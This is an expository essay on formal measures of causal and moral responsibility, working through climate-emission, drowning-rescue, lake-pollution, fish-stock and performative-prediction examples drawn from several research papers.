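Each agent gets 0 for choosing low emissions. China's score of 66 per cent comes from the scenario in which everyone else chooses low emissions. The probability of harm is then at most 34 per cent if China also chooses low emissions, but could be 100 per cent if it chooses high. The score for the EU and the United States comes from a scenario in which China chooses low emissions and the rest of the world chooses high. Choosing high emissions can then raise the probability from 50 to 100 per cent.

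The scores need not add up to 100 per cent, because they are not shares of the warming. They support the conclusion that a smaller emitter cannot escape responsibility by pointing to a larger one.

The difference between scores of 50 and 66 per cent means much less. China's high-emissions choice adds only about 6 per cent more carbon dioxide than that of the EU and the United States. If only the EU and the United States choose high emissions, the total is 580.4 billion tonnes, which Hiller and Heitzig count as within the limit of 580. If they had counted it as above the limit, both agents would have scored 66 per cent. Hiller and Heitzig present the model as a proof of concept. It begins in 2018, and they warn that a realistic assessment should not neglect earlier emissions.

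They also calculate forward-looking responsibility, which under the third measure is the greatest influence an agent could have on the probability of harm in any scenario. This again comes to 50 and 66 per cent. They report the same figures under the fourth measure, but the formula they give for it yields 0 here because it requires high emissions to be worse than low ones whatever the other agents do. The formula in their 2020 paper, which is based on the most negligent choice available, does yield 50 and 66 per cent.

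### Hesitating and failing twice

In most of these examples, each agent acts only once. Hiller and Heitzig's "hesitation" is the simplest case in which an agent acts twice and its first act changes what it can do later. An agent sees a stranger drowning and can rescue him now or hesitate. If the agent hesitates, then with probability p it will be too late to rescue him. Otherwise the agent gets a second chance, which it can take or decline.

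The table gives the results for p = 0.3. Baier and colleagues' two backward definitions agree here because an immediate rescue was certain to succeed.

| What happens | Risk taken (third measure) | Backward responsibility for a death, Baier and colleagues | Sees to the rescue, Shi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescues at once | 0 | no death | yes |
| Hesitates, then rescues | 0.3 | no death | no |
| Hesitates, and it is too late | 0.3 | 1 | no rescue |
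| Hesitates, then declines the second chance | 1.3 | 1 | no rescue |

Hiller and Heitzig say that someone who hesitates and then helps a stranger is responsible for the risk, because only chance separates this person from one who hesitates and finds that it is too late. Baier and colleagues assign no backward responsibility, because their definition applies only if the stranger dies. Specifying the outcome resolves most of the disagreement, because the agent caused a 0.3 probability of death that an immediate rescue would have avoided, but did not cause a death. Under Shi's definition, the late rescue accordingly does not earn full credit, but it does not count as a killing either.

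The second row therefore seems to record the risk correctly, but the third is more doubtful. If the stranger drowns because the agent hesitated, a score of 0.3 understates what the agent brought about. The stranger would have lived if the agent had acted at once, so the hesitation was a but-for cause of his death.

Hiller and Heitzig argue that an agent who declines both chances (the last row) should be fully responsible, which would be a score of 1, but their formula gives 1.3. The formula adds the 0.3 risk from hesitating to the risk of 1 from declining the second chance, even though the second chance arises only 70 per cent of the time. Weighting the second failure by that probability gives 0.3 + 0.7 × 1 = 1. The policy-level comparison also gives 1, because always declining raises the probability of death from 0 to 1.

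Heitzig and Hiller discuss a starker case, in which a former lifeguard passes someone having a heart attack. If she helps at once, the victim survives. If she hesitates, she can still try to help, but it is ambiguous whether late help would work. If she never helps, the first two measures give her a score of 1, and the third and fourth give her 2. Treating her two decisions as one choice among three courses of action lowers her score on the third and fourth measures from 2 to 1. Heitzig and Hiller think a measure need not be independent of this kind of redescription, since she has failed twice in a row.

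The score of 2 comes from two different scenarios. Her hesitation gets the full score in the scenario where late help is useless, and her later refusal gets it in the scenario where late help works. Her two failures don't both make a difference in any single scenario. She acted recklessly twice, and a court might well punish her more severely for persisting, but there was only one death to be responsible for. The same applies to the paper's example of a two-round vote, in which a person who votes for the harmful option in both rounds scores 2.

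### Whether to take one's own later choices as given

The score of 0.3 for hesitating assumes that the agent will make the rescue if it gets the chance. If the agent will instead decline, hesitating leads to death in every case, and one might say that hesitating already raised the probability of death from 0 to 1. Philosophers have debated for decades which assumption to make.

Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter gave the standard example in 1986. Professor Procrastinate is invited to review a book. He is the best person to review it and has the time, so the best course would be to accept and write the review. But if he accepted, he would keep putting it off and never write it, though only his own choices would prevent him. That would be worse than declining and letting someone less qualified write it.

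Actualists, including Jackson and Pargetter, hold that he ought to decline, because one should judge an act by what would actually follow from it. Possibilists hold that he ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best course open to him.

The main argument for actualism is that the possibilist's advice leads to the worst result. If a colleague were certain to neglect the review, nobody would recommend him for it, and it is hard to see why the professor should ignore the same fact about himself. Possibilists reply that the professor controls his own choices but not his colleague's. They add that if his laziness could cancel his duty to accept, he would benefit from a fault he could correct. Actualists can answer that he is still at fault because he ought to accept and write the review, but they must then hold, awkwardly, that he also ought not to accept. On an intermediate view,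 he should accept if he can ensure at the moment of deciding that he will write the review, for example by making a firm enough resolution. If no resolution would last, he should decline.

The same dispute affects responsibility for effects. Suppose a factory manager can release some diluted waste today, which will kill 10 fish, or store all of it for treatment next month. If she stores it and then treats it, no fish will die, but if she leaves it untreated, the tank will burst and kill 100. If she stored it, she would keep putting the treatment off.

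On an actualist comparison, storing the waste is responsible for 90 extra deaths, and releasing it today would save 90 fish. Advising her to release it is sound, but it would be strange for her to claim credit afterwards for saving 90 fish from her own negligence. On a possibilist comparison, releasing the waste kills 10 fish that she could have saved, while storing it does no harm in itself, and her later failure to treat it kills all 100.

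Hiller and Heitzig's third measure is possibilist about the agent's own choices but cautious about everyone else's. If the harm is the burst tank, storing the waste scores 0 when the same manager will be in charge next month, because she can still treat it. Storing scores 1 if a successor takes over, because the successor might not treat it. A manager can be held to her own future conduct but cannot control her successor's, so this is a defensible way to assign responsibility, though it would be a poor way to predict whether the tank will burst.

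Actualists and possibilists can agree about the harm done by the manager's conduct as a whole. If she stores the waste and neglects it, 100 fish die that would have lived under the best policy open to her, and 90 that would have lived if she had released the waste at once. Which figure applies depends on the baseline. The two views differ over how to divide the harm between her two decisions. This matters most when someone has to advise her before the first decision, or when different people make the two decisions.

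## Theory for processes in which effects accumulate

Consider a constructed example. A lake keeps 90 per cent of its pollutant overnight, a factory adds one unit every day, and the fish die as soon as the stock of pollutant exceeds 8 units. If the water is clean at the start, the stock after the discharge on day n is

10(1 − 0.9<sup>n</sup>).

This comes to 7.94 on day 15 and 8.15 on day 16, so the fish die on day 16.

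If the factory had skipped only the first discharge, the fish would have died on day 17. If it had skipped only the sixteenth, they would have died on day 20. Each of the sixteen discharges was therefore a but-for cause of the fish dying on day 16. But none of them was a but-for cause of the fish dying at all, because later discharges would have killed them within a few days. The factory's policy was a but-for cause of both the death on day 16 and the fish dying at all, because if it had discharged half a unit a day, the stock would never have passed 5 and the fish would have lived.

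Here too, the separate effects do not sum to the combined effect. Cancelling any one of the first sixteen discharges delays the deaths by one to four days, and these sixteen delays total 33 days. Cancelling all sixteen, so that the factory starts on day 17, delays the deaths by only 16 days. If the factory never starts, the fish do not die at all.

The effect of a discharge also depends on what the factory does later. Suppose the factory closes permanently on the evening of day 16. If it had skipped any one discharge, the stock would have peaked below 8, so each discharge was a but-for cause of the fish dying at all. Whether Monday's waste killed the fish in this sense can therefore depend on a decision the factory made after they died, because that decision determines whether they would have survived for long without Monday's waste.

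### How much of the present state an agent caused

Stecher and Baumgärtner replace the but-for test's yes-or-no answer with a percentage. They consider a system whose state is a single quantity that cannot be negative, such as a stock of fish or pollutant, and ask how much of that quantity at a given time was caused by an earlier action. Their measure is the product of two degrees.

The degree of sufficiency is the relative difference that the action makes. If the state is x′ with the action and would have been x without it, the degree is

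|x′ − x| / max(x′, x).

The remainder is nature's share, so the agent and nature together always account for 100 per cent.

The degree of necessity depends on how much more probable the action made the observed state. If the probability of a state close to the observed one is p′ with the action and p without it, the degree is

(p′ − p) / p′,

or 0 if the action did not raise the probability. An action that raises it from 0.1 to 0.4 has degree 0.75, while one that raises it from 0.6 to 0.9 has degree 0.33, although both add 30 percentage points. Where chance plays no part, the degree of necessity is 1 and only the degree of sufficiency matters.

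When chance does affect the stock, an investigator has to work out what the same good and bad years would have produced without the action. The model describes how the stock changes apart from chance, so she can infer the random shocks from the record, then rerun the model with the same shocks but without the action.

The product of the two degrees can be zero even when the agent's action changed the outcome. Suppose a company halves a fish stock, and a run of good years brings it back to the size that an unfished stock would typically have. That size was more probable without the catch, so the company has no responsibility for it on this measure, even though an unfished stock would have grown larger in the same good years.

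The measure gives a sensible answer for the pollutant in the lake. On day 16, 0.21 units of the first discharge remain, as does the whole unit of the sixteenth. If we compare the lake with one that lacks only the discharge in question, the first discharge is responsible for 2.5 per cent of the stock and the sixteenth for 12.3 per cent. The sixteen percentages add up to 100 because the stock is the sum of what remains of each discharge.

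All the fish are dead on day 16. If any one discharge had not happened, they would all have been alive that day, so each discharge is 100 per cent responsible for their deaths. But they would have been dead by day 20 even without any one of these discharges, so none of them makes a difference to whether the fish are alive then. An investigator can divide up the pollutant day by day, but she cannot work out from this how to divide up the deaths.

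### Effects that fade and effects that last

Stecher and Baumgärtner apply their measure mainly to a fish stock that grows towards the capacity of its habitat. In their main example, the stock starts at 40, the capacity is 80 and the growth rate is 0.05. The units could be tonnes and years. The agent acts only once, at the start, but it may act by choosing a rule that it then follows indefinitely. The table shows the results of their formula when nothing is random.

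| What the agent changes | Example | Responsibility at first | Responsibility in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | catches 20 tonnes at once | 50% | 0 |
| Attractor (the level at which the stock settles) | reduces the capacity to 60 | 0 | 25% |
| Rate | doubles the growth rate | 0 | 0, after a peak of about 17% |
| Control strategy, fixed amount | catches 1 tonne every year | 0 | 50% |
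| Control strategy, fixed fraction | catches fish at a yearly rate of 10% of the stock | 0 | 100% |

After a single large catch, the stock recovers, and responsibility for its size drops below 10 per cent after about 57 years. The fixed yearly catch equals the yearly growth, so the stock stays at 40 tonnes, but responsibility rises to 50 per cent because the stock would have doubled without fishing. Someone who compared the stock only with its starting value would conclude that the fishing had no effect.

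An agent can also change the system's volatility, meaning how strongly chance affects it. If the agent makes good and bad years more extreme, its expected responsibility rises from zero and stays positive. The further the stock ends up from its expected size, the greater the agent's responsibility for what actually happened.

A threshold can make the effect of a single act permanent. In another version of the model, the stock dies out if it falls below 30 tonnes. The catch of 20 tonnes then leaves too few fish for the stock to recover, and the agent's responsibility rises from 50 towards 100 per cent instead of fading.

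The two economists generalise from such examples that, without thresholds, the effects of changing the starting value or the rate vanish, while the effects of the other changes last. They describe these results as well-founded conjectures, not theorems, and exclude systems that cycle or behave chaotically.

The distinction helps to explain why the act-level and policy-level comparisons give different results for the lake. A single discharge changes a starting value, whereas discharging every day is a control strategy. Less than 1 per cent of a single discharge remains after 44 days. Over time, each discharge's share of the pollutant shrinks towards zero, while the factory's share stays at 100 per cent.

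A fading percentage can also obscure a large total loss. The fish stock eventually recovers from the single catch, but until then the lake holds fewer fish, and the shortfall adds up to about 1,100 tonne-years (a tonne-year is one tonne missing for one year). As an extension of their work, Stecher and Baumgärtner suggest measuring responsibility for the whole course of the stock. That measure would be more useful to someone who lives off the fish than the agent's responsibility in year 100.

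They conclude from the timing that, if liability is proportional to causal responsibility, an agent should pay the percentage that applies when the damage occurs, not the one that applied when it acted. They also conclude that an agent's duties should end when its influence on the system becomes negligible, since nobody can have a duty to achieve what they cannot influence. Society has to decide what counts as negligible. With a cut-off of 10 per cent, the agent who doubles the growth rate has a significant influence from about year 5 to year 41.

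A cut-off is reasonable for an isolated act but risky when effects accumulate. On day 16, only the last two discharges each account for more than 10 per cent of the pollutant in the lake. A 10 per cent cut-off would treat the other fourteen as negligible, although together they supply more than three quarters of the pollutant. An assessor who uses the cut-off should therefore apply it to the policy rather than to each discharge.

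### How much a decision matters

An agent with forward-looking responsibility needs to know what depends on its next decision. Botta, Brede and colleagues (2021), in *Responsibility Under Uncertainty*, measure this by comparing the best available option with the worst. If v is the value of the best option and v′ that of the worst, the decision matters to the degree

(v − v′) / v.

Both values assume that everyone decides as well as possible afterwards. The degree is 0 if there is only one option or if all options lead to the same results with the same probabilities.

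Their example is a simplified climate decision. About once a decade, humanity, treated as one decision-maker, either starts a "green" transition away from carbon or delays it further. The model has eight states, which record whether the transition has started, whether wealth is high or low, and whether the world is committed to severe climate impacts. Neither the transition nor the commitment can be reversed. At first, the transition has not started, wealth is high, and the world is not committed to severe impacts.

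They chose the following probabilities to illustrate the method:

- A decision to start or to delay takes effect with probability 0.9.
- In a rich economy, starting the transition leads to low wealth with probability 0.7, compared with 0.3 if it does not start.
- The risk of becoming committed to severe impacts in the first decade is 0.1 with the transition and 0.3 without it. In later decades it is 0.1 and 0.7.

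A decade counts as good if it ends with high wealth and no commitment. Over seven decades, humanity can expect 2.02 good decades if it decides to start now and 1.67 if it delays, so the decision matters to degree 0.17. In the same state a decade later, with another seven decades to come, the degree is 0.57, because delay has become much more dangerous.

This does not mean that the present generation can relax. Botta and colleagues point out that the next generation may never face the choice in that state. They add that this is especially true if the present generation delays, but their own probabilities imply the reverse. The next generation has a 0.44 chance of facing this more critical decision if the present generation decides to delay, and a 0.05 chance if it decides to start. The goal in the model does not penalize delay for this difference.

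The degree depends on the horizon, the goal and what later generations do. The paper reports the 0.17 figure and which option is better at each horizon for the combined goal. The other figures in the table follow from the paper's probabilities.

| Goal | Decades considered | Later generations | Better choice now | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High wealth and no commitment | 1 | none | delay | 0.38 |
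| High wealth and no commitment | 2 | decide optimally | delay | 0.04 |
| High wealth and no commitment | 3 | decide optimally | start | 0.09 |
| High wealth and no commitment | 7 | decide optimally | start | 0.17 |
| High wealth and no commitment | 7 | always delay | start | 0.53 |
| No commitment | 7 | decide optimally | start | 0.22 |
| High wealth | 7 | decide optimally | delay | 0.10 |

Botta and colleagues regard this dependence on the goal as useful, because negotiators who learn that a decision matters little for their own goals can more easily compromise on it.

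The assumption about later generations has the largest effect in the table. Delaying now matters little if they would make up for it, but the present decision matters three times as much if they would always delay too. The dispute between possibilists and actualists therefore also arises between generations. The standard calculation is possibilist because it assumes the best later choices, so it may understate the importance of the first generation's decision. Botta and colleagues accept that anyone who expects later generations to choose worse should put that expectation into the calculation instead.

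### Doing the right thing when success is unlikely

To test whether a decision matters less when it is less likely to take effect, Botta and colleagues vary the chance that a decision to start the transition succeeds, while a decision to delay still leads to a start with probability 0.1. The degree to which the first decision matters rises from 0.155 when success is certain to 0.199 when the chance of success is 0.6, then falls to 0.100 when it is 0.2 and to zero when it is 0.1. Starting remains the better choice until the chance of success falls to 0.1. They conclude that a "moral" approach, doing the right thing even as success becomes less likely, is rational over a wide range of uncertainty.

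The degree rises at first because the lower chance of success also applies to later generations. If every later decision to start succeeds, they can easily make up for a missed start, so starting the transition in the first decade adds only 0.36 good decades. If such decisions succeed with probability 0.6, it adds 0.71. This larger gain outweighs the lower chance of success now. For the decision a decade later, by contrast, the degree falls steadily, from 0.58 when success is certain to 0.23 when its probability is 0.2.

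The conclusion also depends on an assumption about failed attempts. In this model they do no harm, since the economy is harmed only if the transition starts. So if the transition is worth starting, deciding to start is better than delaying whenever the decision makes a start more likely. If failed attempts also did harm, delay would be better when the chance of success was low enough. And if wealth is the only goal, delay is better even when success is likely, so the calculation alone cannot show that starting is right, because that depends on the goal.

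### Dividing responsibility among the steps of a process

Engineers use formal verification to check whether a system can ever violate its specification, for example by reaching an error. If it can, the check may produce a failing run, a sequence of states leading to the violation. Such runs can be so long that the engineer cannot tell where things went wrong. In *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety*, Baier, Klatt and colleagues (2025) divide responsibility for the failure among the system's states.

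One way to assign responsibility for a failure to individual states is to choose a set of states and let the system do anything it is capable of in them. In every other state on the failing run, the system must do what it did in that run. If it can now avoid the failure, the set is sufficient. A state is responsible if adding it makes some insufficient set sufficient, and the Shapley value determines its share of the responsibility.

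States outside the run need a separate assumption, since nobody observed what the system would do there. The optimistic version assumes the system would try to meet the specification, and the pessimistic version assumes it would try to violate it.

In a 100-day model of the lake, where each state records the day and the stock of pollutant, the optimistic and pessimistic versions give very different results. The failing run passes through sixteen states in which the factory could have held back its waste. In the optimistic version, each of these states is sufficient alone, because the factory could have stopped discharging altogether after one clean day, so each state's share is 1/16. In the pessimistic version, even all sixteen together are insufficient, because the first clean day puts the lake in a state that the run never reached, where the factory resumes its daily discharges and kills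 the fish by day 20.

The optimistic shares are equal because they measure opportunities to change course, and there was one each day. The shares of the pollutant, which range from 2.5 to 12.3 per cent, measure how much waste was left. An engineer deciding where to repair a system needs to know about the opportunities, whereas a court dividing the cost of a clean-up would care more about the waste.

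The optimistic shares can be unequal if the specification requires something to happen repeatedly, as when a server must keep answering requests. Two states may then be sufficient together even though neither helps alone. Baier and Klatt's group prove that an algorithm can still find all the responsible states in time polynomial in the system's size. In the pessimistic version, the same task is NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known.

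*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) divides responsibility among agents whose actions have uncertain results. In one example, two self-driving cars approach a junction in snow, neither brakes, and they crash. If the first car had braked, it would still have failed to stop with probability 0.2, and the second with probability 0.6. The cars crash only if both fail to stop.

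For each group of cars, Mu and Najib calculate the lowest possible probability of a crash if the cars in that group act as they did and the others do their best to prevent it:

- 1 if both cars act as they did;
- 0.6 if only the first does, since the second may fail to stop;
- 0.2 if only the second does;
- 0.12 if both try to stop, since both may fail.

Averaging over the two orders in which the cars can join the group, the first car's share is

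½ × (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64,

and the second car's share is 0.24 by the same method. The first bears more responsibility because it was better able to stop. The shares add up to 0.88, and the remaining 0.12 is the risk that no conduct could have removed. Separating out the unavoidable risk is an advantage over a method that divides the whole outcome among the agents.

The method also covers longer processes if the outcome includes a deadline, as in "a crash within two steps". Someone has to choose the deadline, which is part of the outcome the agents are responsible for.

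### Objections to the choice of horizon and outcome

A critic can object that all these measures let an assessor choose the answer by choosing the horizon or the description of the harm. Suppose an angling club holds a competition at the lake on day 18. If any one of discharges 12 to 16 had been cancelled, the fish would still have been alive that day, so each of those discharges was a but-for cause of the failed competition. Discharges 1 to 11 were not, because cancelling any one of them would have delayed the fish's death to day 18 at the latest. All sixteen discharges helped to kill the fish on day 16, but the fish would have been dead by day 20 even if any one discharge had been cancelled.

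These answers do not conflict, because they concern different harms. The club lost a competition, and a conservation group lost a population. Each can state its loss before anyone calculates responsibility, and that determines which date matters. The policy-level answer is the same for both, because if the factory had never discharged, the fish would have been alive on day 18 and every later day.

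In the climate model, by contrast, the better choice depends on the horizon, changing from delay to start when the horizon is extended from two decades to three. Botta and colleagues reply that only a very short-sighted decision-maker would prefer delay. This is a reason to use the longer horizon, but it is a judgement about whose welfare should count, which we cannot derive from any measure of causal responsibility.

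An agent's percentage of responsibility can depend on which quantity describes the state, even when the harm is the same. An agent who catches 20 of the 40 tonnes of fish in a lake is 50 per cent responsible for the size of the stock at that moment. If the lake can hold 80 tonnes, one could equally describe the state by the unused capacity, which the catch raises from 40 to 60 tonnes. The same formula then makes the agent only 33 per cent responsible. A court that awarded damages in proportion to these percentages would need a reason for preferring one quantity, such as that people value the fish and not the unused capacity.

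When a system involves chance, Stecher and Baumgärtner must also decide how close to the observed state another state has to be to count as the same outcome. They use a range of 10 per cent in either direction and find that other widths make little difference in their example. But a range wide enough to include everything that could have happened has a probability of 1 with or without the action, so the agent's responsibility would be zero.

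A simple case contradicts Mu and Najib's general safeguard, the claim that an agent's share of responsibility cannot fall when an avoidable outcome is described more broadly. Suppose two factories, North and South, both discharge waste into a lake. If the outcome is that the lake receives waste from both, each has a share of 1/2. If the outcome is that the lake receives waste from South, which is broader because it includes cases where North does not discharge, South's share is 1 and North's is 0. This result is sensible, since North had no influence on what South did, but it also shows that an assessor can reduce an agent's share to 0 by describing the outcome more broadly.

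### Contributors that a single-agent model leaves out

Stecher and Baumgärtner model one agent and treat everything else as nature. This works for a lake with one factory. Suppose that several factories each emit an equal share of the daily unit of pollutant. The stock of pollutant follows the same course and the fish still die on day 16, but the effect of any one factory depends on how many others there are.

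With five factories, removing one would reduce the daily discharge to 0.8 units. The stock would then approach 8 without exceeding it and the fish would live, so each factory's policy is a but-for cause of their deaths. With six, removing one would only postpone the deaths to day 31, so no factory's policy is a but-for cause of the fish dying at some time, although each factory discharges nearly as much as before. Comparing policies solves the problem of overdetermination by one agent's repeated acts, but the policies of several agents can still overdetermine an effect.

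A model that assesses each factory by treating the other five as part of nature would therefore show no lasting effect on the fish from any of them. For agents who act one after another, Stecher and Baumgärtner suggest that the baseline should be the system as earlier agents left it. If the six factories open in order, the fifth is then fully responsible for the fish eventually dying, because four factories would never have killed them and five would. The sixth can only make them die sooner. But the fifth polluted no more than any of the four before it, so its responsibility depends entirely on its place in the order.

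The Shapley value avoids both results. Mu and Najib's method gives each of the six factories a share of 1/6 if they open together, because they are alike in every respect that affects the outcome. An investigator can calculate these shares only if she knows about all six factories and what would have happened under every combination of them. A single-agent model requires much less information and is often good enough for the pollutant itself. Each factory is responsible for a sixth of the stock, and an investigator who can measure the total can work this out without identifying all the other factories.

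The climate model combines all contributors into a single decision-maker. Botta and colleagues explain the 10 per cent chance that a decision fails partly by competition between global players and the slowness of legislation. A government that obstructs the transition therefore appears in the model only as part of the chance that humanity's decision fails, and has no responsibility of its own. They acknowledge that it is not obvious how to apply their measure when a collective decision emerges from many individual ones. Until someone extends it, the measure can show when a decision is important, but not who among those involved is responsible for the result.

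## How models are made more realistic step by step, shown on predictions that change outcomes

No model of the lake or the climate includes everything that affects responsibility in a real process. Theorists usually begin with a simple model and add complications one at a time. Performative prediction, the study of predictions that alter what they predict, is a complete example of this method. Researchers began with data that the predictions don't affect and extended the same problem to data that depend on every prediction made so far.

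Suppose a bank uses a predictor, meaning a program trained on past data, to forecast which borrowers will default. It charges higher interest to borrowers with a high predicted risk, which makes them more likely to default. The bank is the agent, and the question is which defaults it caused.

### Stage one: the data ignore the predictor

Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from a fixed source. Training a predictor means looking for the parameters θ with the lowest average loss, a measure of forecasting error. With enough data, the predictor should do about as well on new borrowers as on past ones. In this model, the bank cannot be responsible for any default, because no default depends on a forecast.

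In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that an authoritative economic forecast changes the economy and so invalidates itself. Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon replied in the 1950s that a public forecast can still come true (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023, *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*). Suppose a candidate's share of the vote depends on the share a pollster predicts, and small changes in the prediction never make the result jump. If the pollster predicts 0 per cent, the result is at least 0, and if the pollster predicts 100 per cent, it is at most 100. Some prediction from 0 to 100 must therefore match the result exactly. That prediction is accurate, but publishing it may still change who wins.

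### Stage two: each predictor produces its own data

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) lets the data depend on the predictor. Its distribution map D gives the distribution D(θ) of borrowers and outcomes that results if the bank uses predictor θ. The map never changes, so the same predictor produces the same distribution whenever the bank uses it. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) says the environment reacts to each predictor "as if it were the first model deployed". The bank therefore faces a stationary repeated decision with independent rounds.

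Let ℓ(z; θ) be the loss of predictor θ on a case z. Perdomo and colleagues define two kinds of success:

Performatively stable: θ<sub>PS</sub> = argmin<sub>θ</sub> E<sub>z∼D(θ<sub>PS</sub>)</sub> ℓ(z; θ)

Performatively optimal: θ<sub>PO</sub> = argmin<sub>θ</sub> E<sub>z∼D(θ)</sub> ℓ(z; θ).

A predictor is stable if it has the lowest loss on the data it produces, so retraining on those data gives the same predictor again. Stability resembles zero external regret, because all the alternatives are compared on the same data. A predictor is optimal if it has the lowest loss when each predictor is evaluated on the data it would itself produce, which requires the policy-level comparison.

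Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, which can stand for a loan. Borrowers are of two equally common types, riskier (X = 1) and safer (X = −1). The bank forecasts a default probability of 1/2 + θX, and the true probability is

1/2 + μX + εθX,

where μ is how far each type's default probability would lie from 1/2 if forecasts had no influence, and ε is the strength of that influence. The loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 for a default and 0 for repayment. On average it comes to

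1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ².

The stable parameter is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one is μ/(1 − 2ε). The table gives the results for μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.25. The default rates of the riskier and safer borrowers add up to 100 per cent, so if 65 per cent of the riskier ones default, 35 per cent of the safer ones do.

| Predictor | θ | Forecast for riskier borrowers | Riskier borrowers who default | Loss from unpredictable outcomes | Loss from wrong forecasts | Total loss |
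|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its own influence | 0.100 | 60% | 62.5% | 0.2344 | 0.0006 | 0.2350 |
| Stable | 0.133 | 63.3% | 63.3% | 0.2322 | 0 | 0.2322 |
| Optimal | 0.200 | 70% | 65% | 0.2275 | 0.0025 | 0.2300 |

The optimal predictor overstates the risk of the riskier borrowers by five percentage points. It still has the lowest loss because its predictions move both types of borrower further from a 50% chance of default, which makes their outcomes easier to predict.

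Hardt and Mendler-Dünner divide performative success into learning (fitting the current data) and steering (making the data more favourable). In the bank's case, the optimal predictor's advantage over the stable one comes entirely from steering. Switching to the optimal predictor raises the bank's loss on the existing data from 0.2322 to 0.2367, but borrowers then change their behaviour, which lowers the loss to 0.2300.

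### What the predictor is responsible for

If the bank forecast a 50 per cent chance of default for everyone, 60 per cent of the riskier borrowers would default. Compared with that baseline, the optimal predictor causes five more defaults per hundred riskier borrowers and five fewer per hundred safer ones. The total stays the same, so an investigator who looked only at it would find no effect.

The stable predictor's forecasts are exactly right, but the bank that uses it still causes 3.3 extra defaults per hundred riskier borrowers and is responsible for them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable predictors to echo chambers, because the data they produce never contradict them.

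The bank's moral responsibility may also differ between the two predictors. The bank can arrive at the stable one by routine retraining, without realising that its forecasts affect anyone. To find the optimal one, it normally has to learn how borrowers respond, and it then meets the belief condition for moral responsibility. With the optimal predictor, the bank also exaggerates the risk only because this changes what borrowers do, which comes close to intending the change.

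Steering can also help people. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe American school districts that forecast which students will graduate and give extra help to those with poor prospects, so a forecast of failure makes success more likely. This corresponds to a negative ε in the coin example. With ε = −0.25, students who would otherwise have a 40 per cent chance of graduating have a 42 per cent chance under the stable predictor and 41.7 per cent under the optimal one. The optimal predictor helps them slightly less because helping them makes their results harder to predict. "Optimal" refers only to forecasting error, which is a poor guide to whether a predictor's effects are good.

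All these figures compare one predictor with another. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that the 2020 framework omits the case where the institution deploys no predictor, so the effect of deploying one at all is undefined. In the coin example, a forecast of 50 per cent for everyone seems a natural substitute for that case, but a real bank without a predictor would probably rely on loan officers, whose judgements also affect interest rates.

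### What stage two can prove

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable predictor if the loss curves upwards at some minimum rate as θ changes, its slope varies smoothly with the data, and the data respond weakly enough to the predictor. In the coin example, each round of retraining cuts the distance to the stable parameter to a quarter of its previous value, so a bank that starts at 0.1 moves to 0.125, then 0.131, approaching 0.133. Under similar conditions, stable and optimal predictors lie close together.

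Without these conditions there may be no stable predictor. Suppose every outcome is 1 if the forecast is at most 1/2, and 0 if it is higher. A forecaster who retrains on the latest data then alternates between predicting 0 and 1, and is wrong every time. Doctors can cause a similar jump in outcomes if they treat every patient whose predicted risk exceeds a fixed threshold.

The bank can no longer use a single predictor's record to tell the pattern it found from the pattern it created. It can still distinguish them by trying a second predictor and comparing the outcomes. The order of the predictors doesn't matter, because the effects of one don't carry over to the next.

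### Stage three: the data also depend on earlier data

Borrowers may take time to react, or may keep habits they formed under an earlier predictor. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, therefore make each distribution depend on its predecessor as well as the current predictor:

d<sub>t</sub> = Tr(d<sub>t−1</sub>; θ<sub>t</sub>).

The transition rule Tr is fixed, and the distribution is now a state. In one of their examples, a fraction δ of the new distribution comes from the response to the current predictor and the rest from the previous distribution:

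d<sub>t</sub> = (1 − δ)d<sub>t−1</sub> + δD(θ<sub>t</sub>).

Suppose δ is 1/2 in the coin example, and the bank switches from forecasting 50 per cent for everyone to the optimal predictor. The switch causes 2.5 extra defaults per hundred riskier borrowers in the first round, 3.75 in the second and 4.375 in the third, approaching 5. If the bank later switches back, the extra defaults halve each round instead of disappearing at once. An investigator who compares the rounds just before and after the first switch will find only half its eventual effect. She may also blame a harmless new predictor for defaults that its predecessor caused.

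She can no longer tell from one round's outcomes which predictor produced them. In this example, she can still divide the extra defaults among past predictors if she knows δ, because their contributions add up as waste does in the lake. She could not do this if the transition rule had a threshold.

Brown and colleagues prove that retraining still converges, but under a stricter condition. They show why with a forecast θ of an outcome d that follows the rule

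d<sub>t</sub> = 1 + εd<sub>t−1</sub> + εθ<sub>t</sub>,

where retraining sets the next forecast equal to the last outcome. With ε = 0.6 and no memory term εd<sub>t−1</sub>, the forecasts would settle at 2.5. With the memory term, each forecast is 1 plus 1.2 times the previous one, so the forecasts grow without limit. A permanent increase of 1 in the forecast raises the outcome by 0.6 at first but by 1.5 in the long run. A stage-two analysis based on the first response would wrongly predict that retraining converges.

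### Stage four: outside change, full history and several predictors

Default rates also change for reasons unrelated to the bank. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, mix the predictor's own effect with an outside process P<sub>t</sub>:

D<sub>t</sub>(θ) = (1 − α<sub>t</sub>)D(θ) + α<sub>t</sub>P<sub>t</sub>,

where α<sub>t</sub> is the share that comes from outside. The stable and optimal predictors now move over time, so retraining can only follow them. Lee and Zrnic prove that its total excess loss, compared with the moving stable predictor, is limited by how far that predictor moves. Outside change also weakens the feedback. If half the data always come from outside, retraining tolerates a response twice as strong as before.

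In a simulation with credit data, a larger outside share made retraining less successful when the outside process changed at random, but more successful when that process stayed constant.

Lee and Zrnic take the shares as given, but someone assigning responsibility would have to estimate them, and the same record of defaults can fit different shares. Suppose defaults among riskier borrowers rise from 60 to 65 per cent after the bank adopts the optimal predictor. If α is 0, the forecasts caused the whole rise. If α is 0.5 and a recession has raised the outside rate to 65 per cent, the overall rate is also 65 per cent. But it would have been 62.5 per cent if the bank had forecast 50 per cent for everyone, so the forecasts caused only half the rise.

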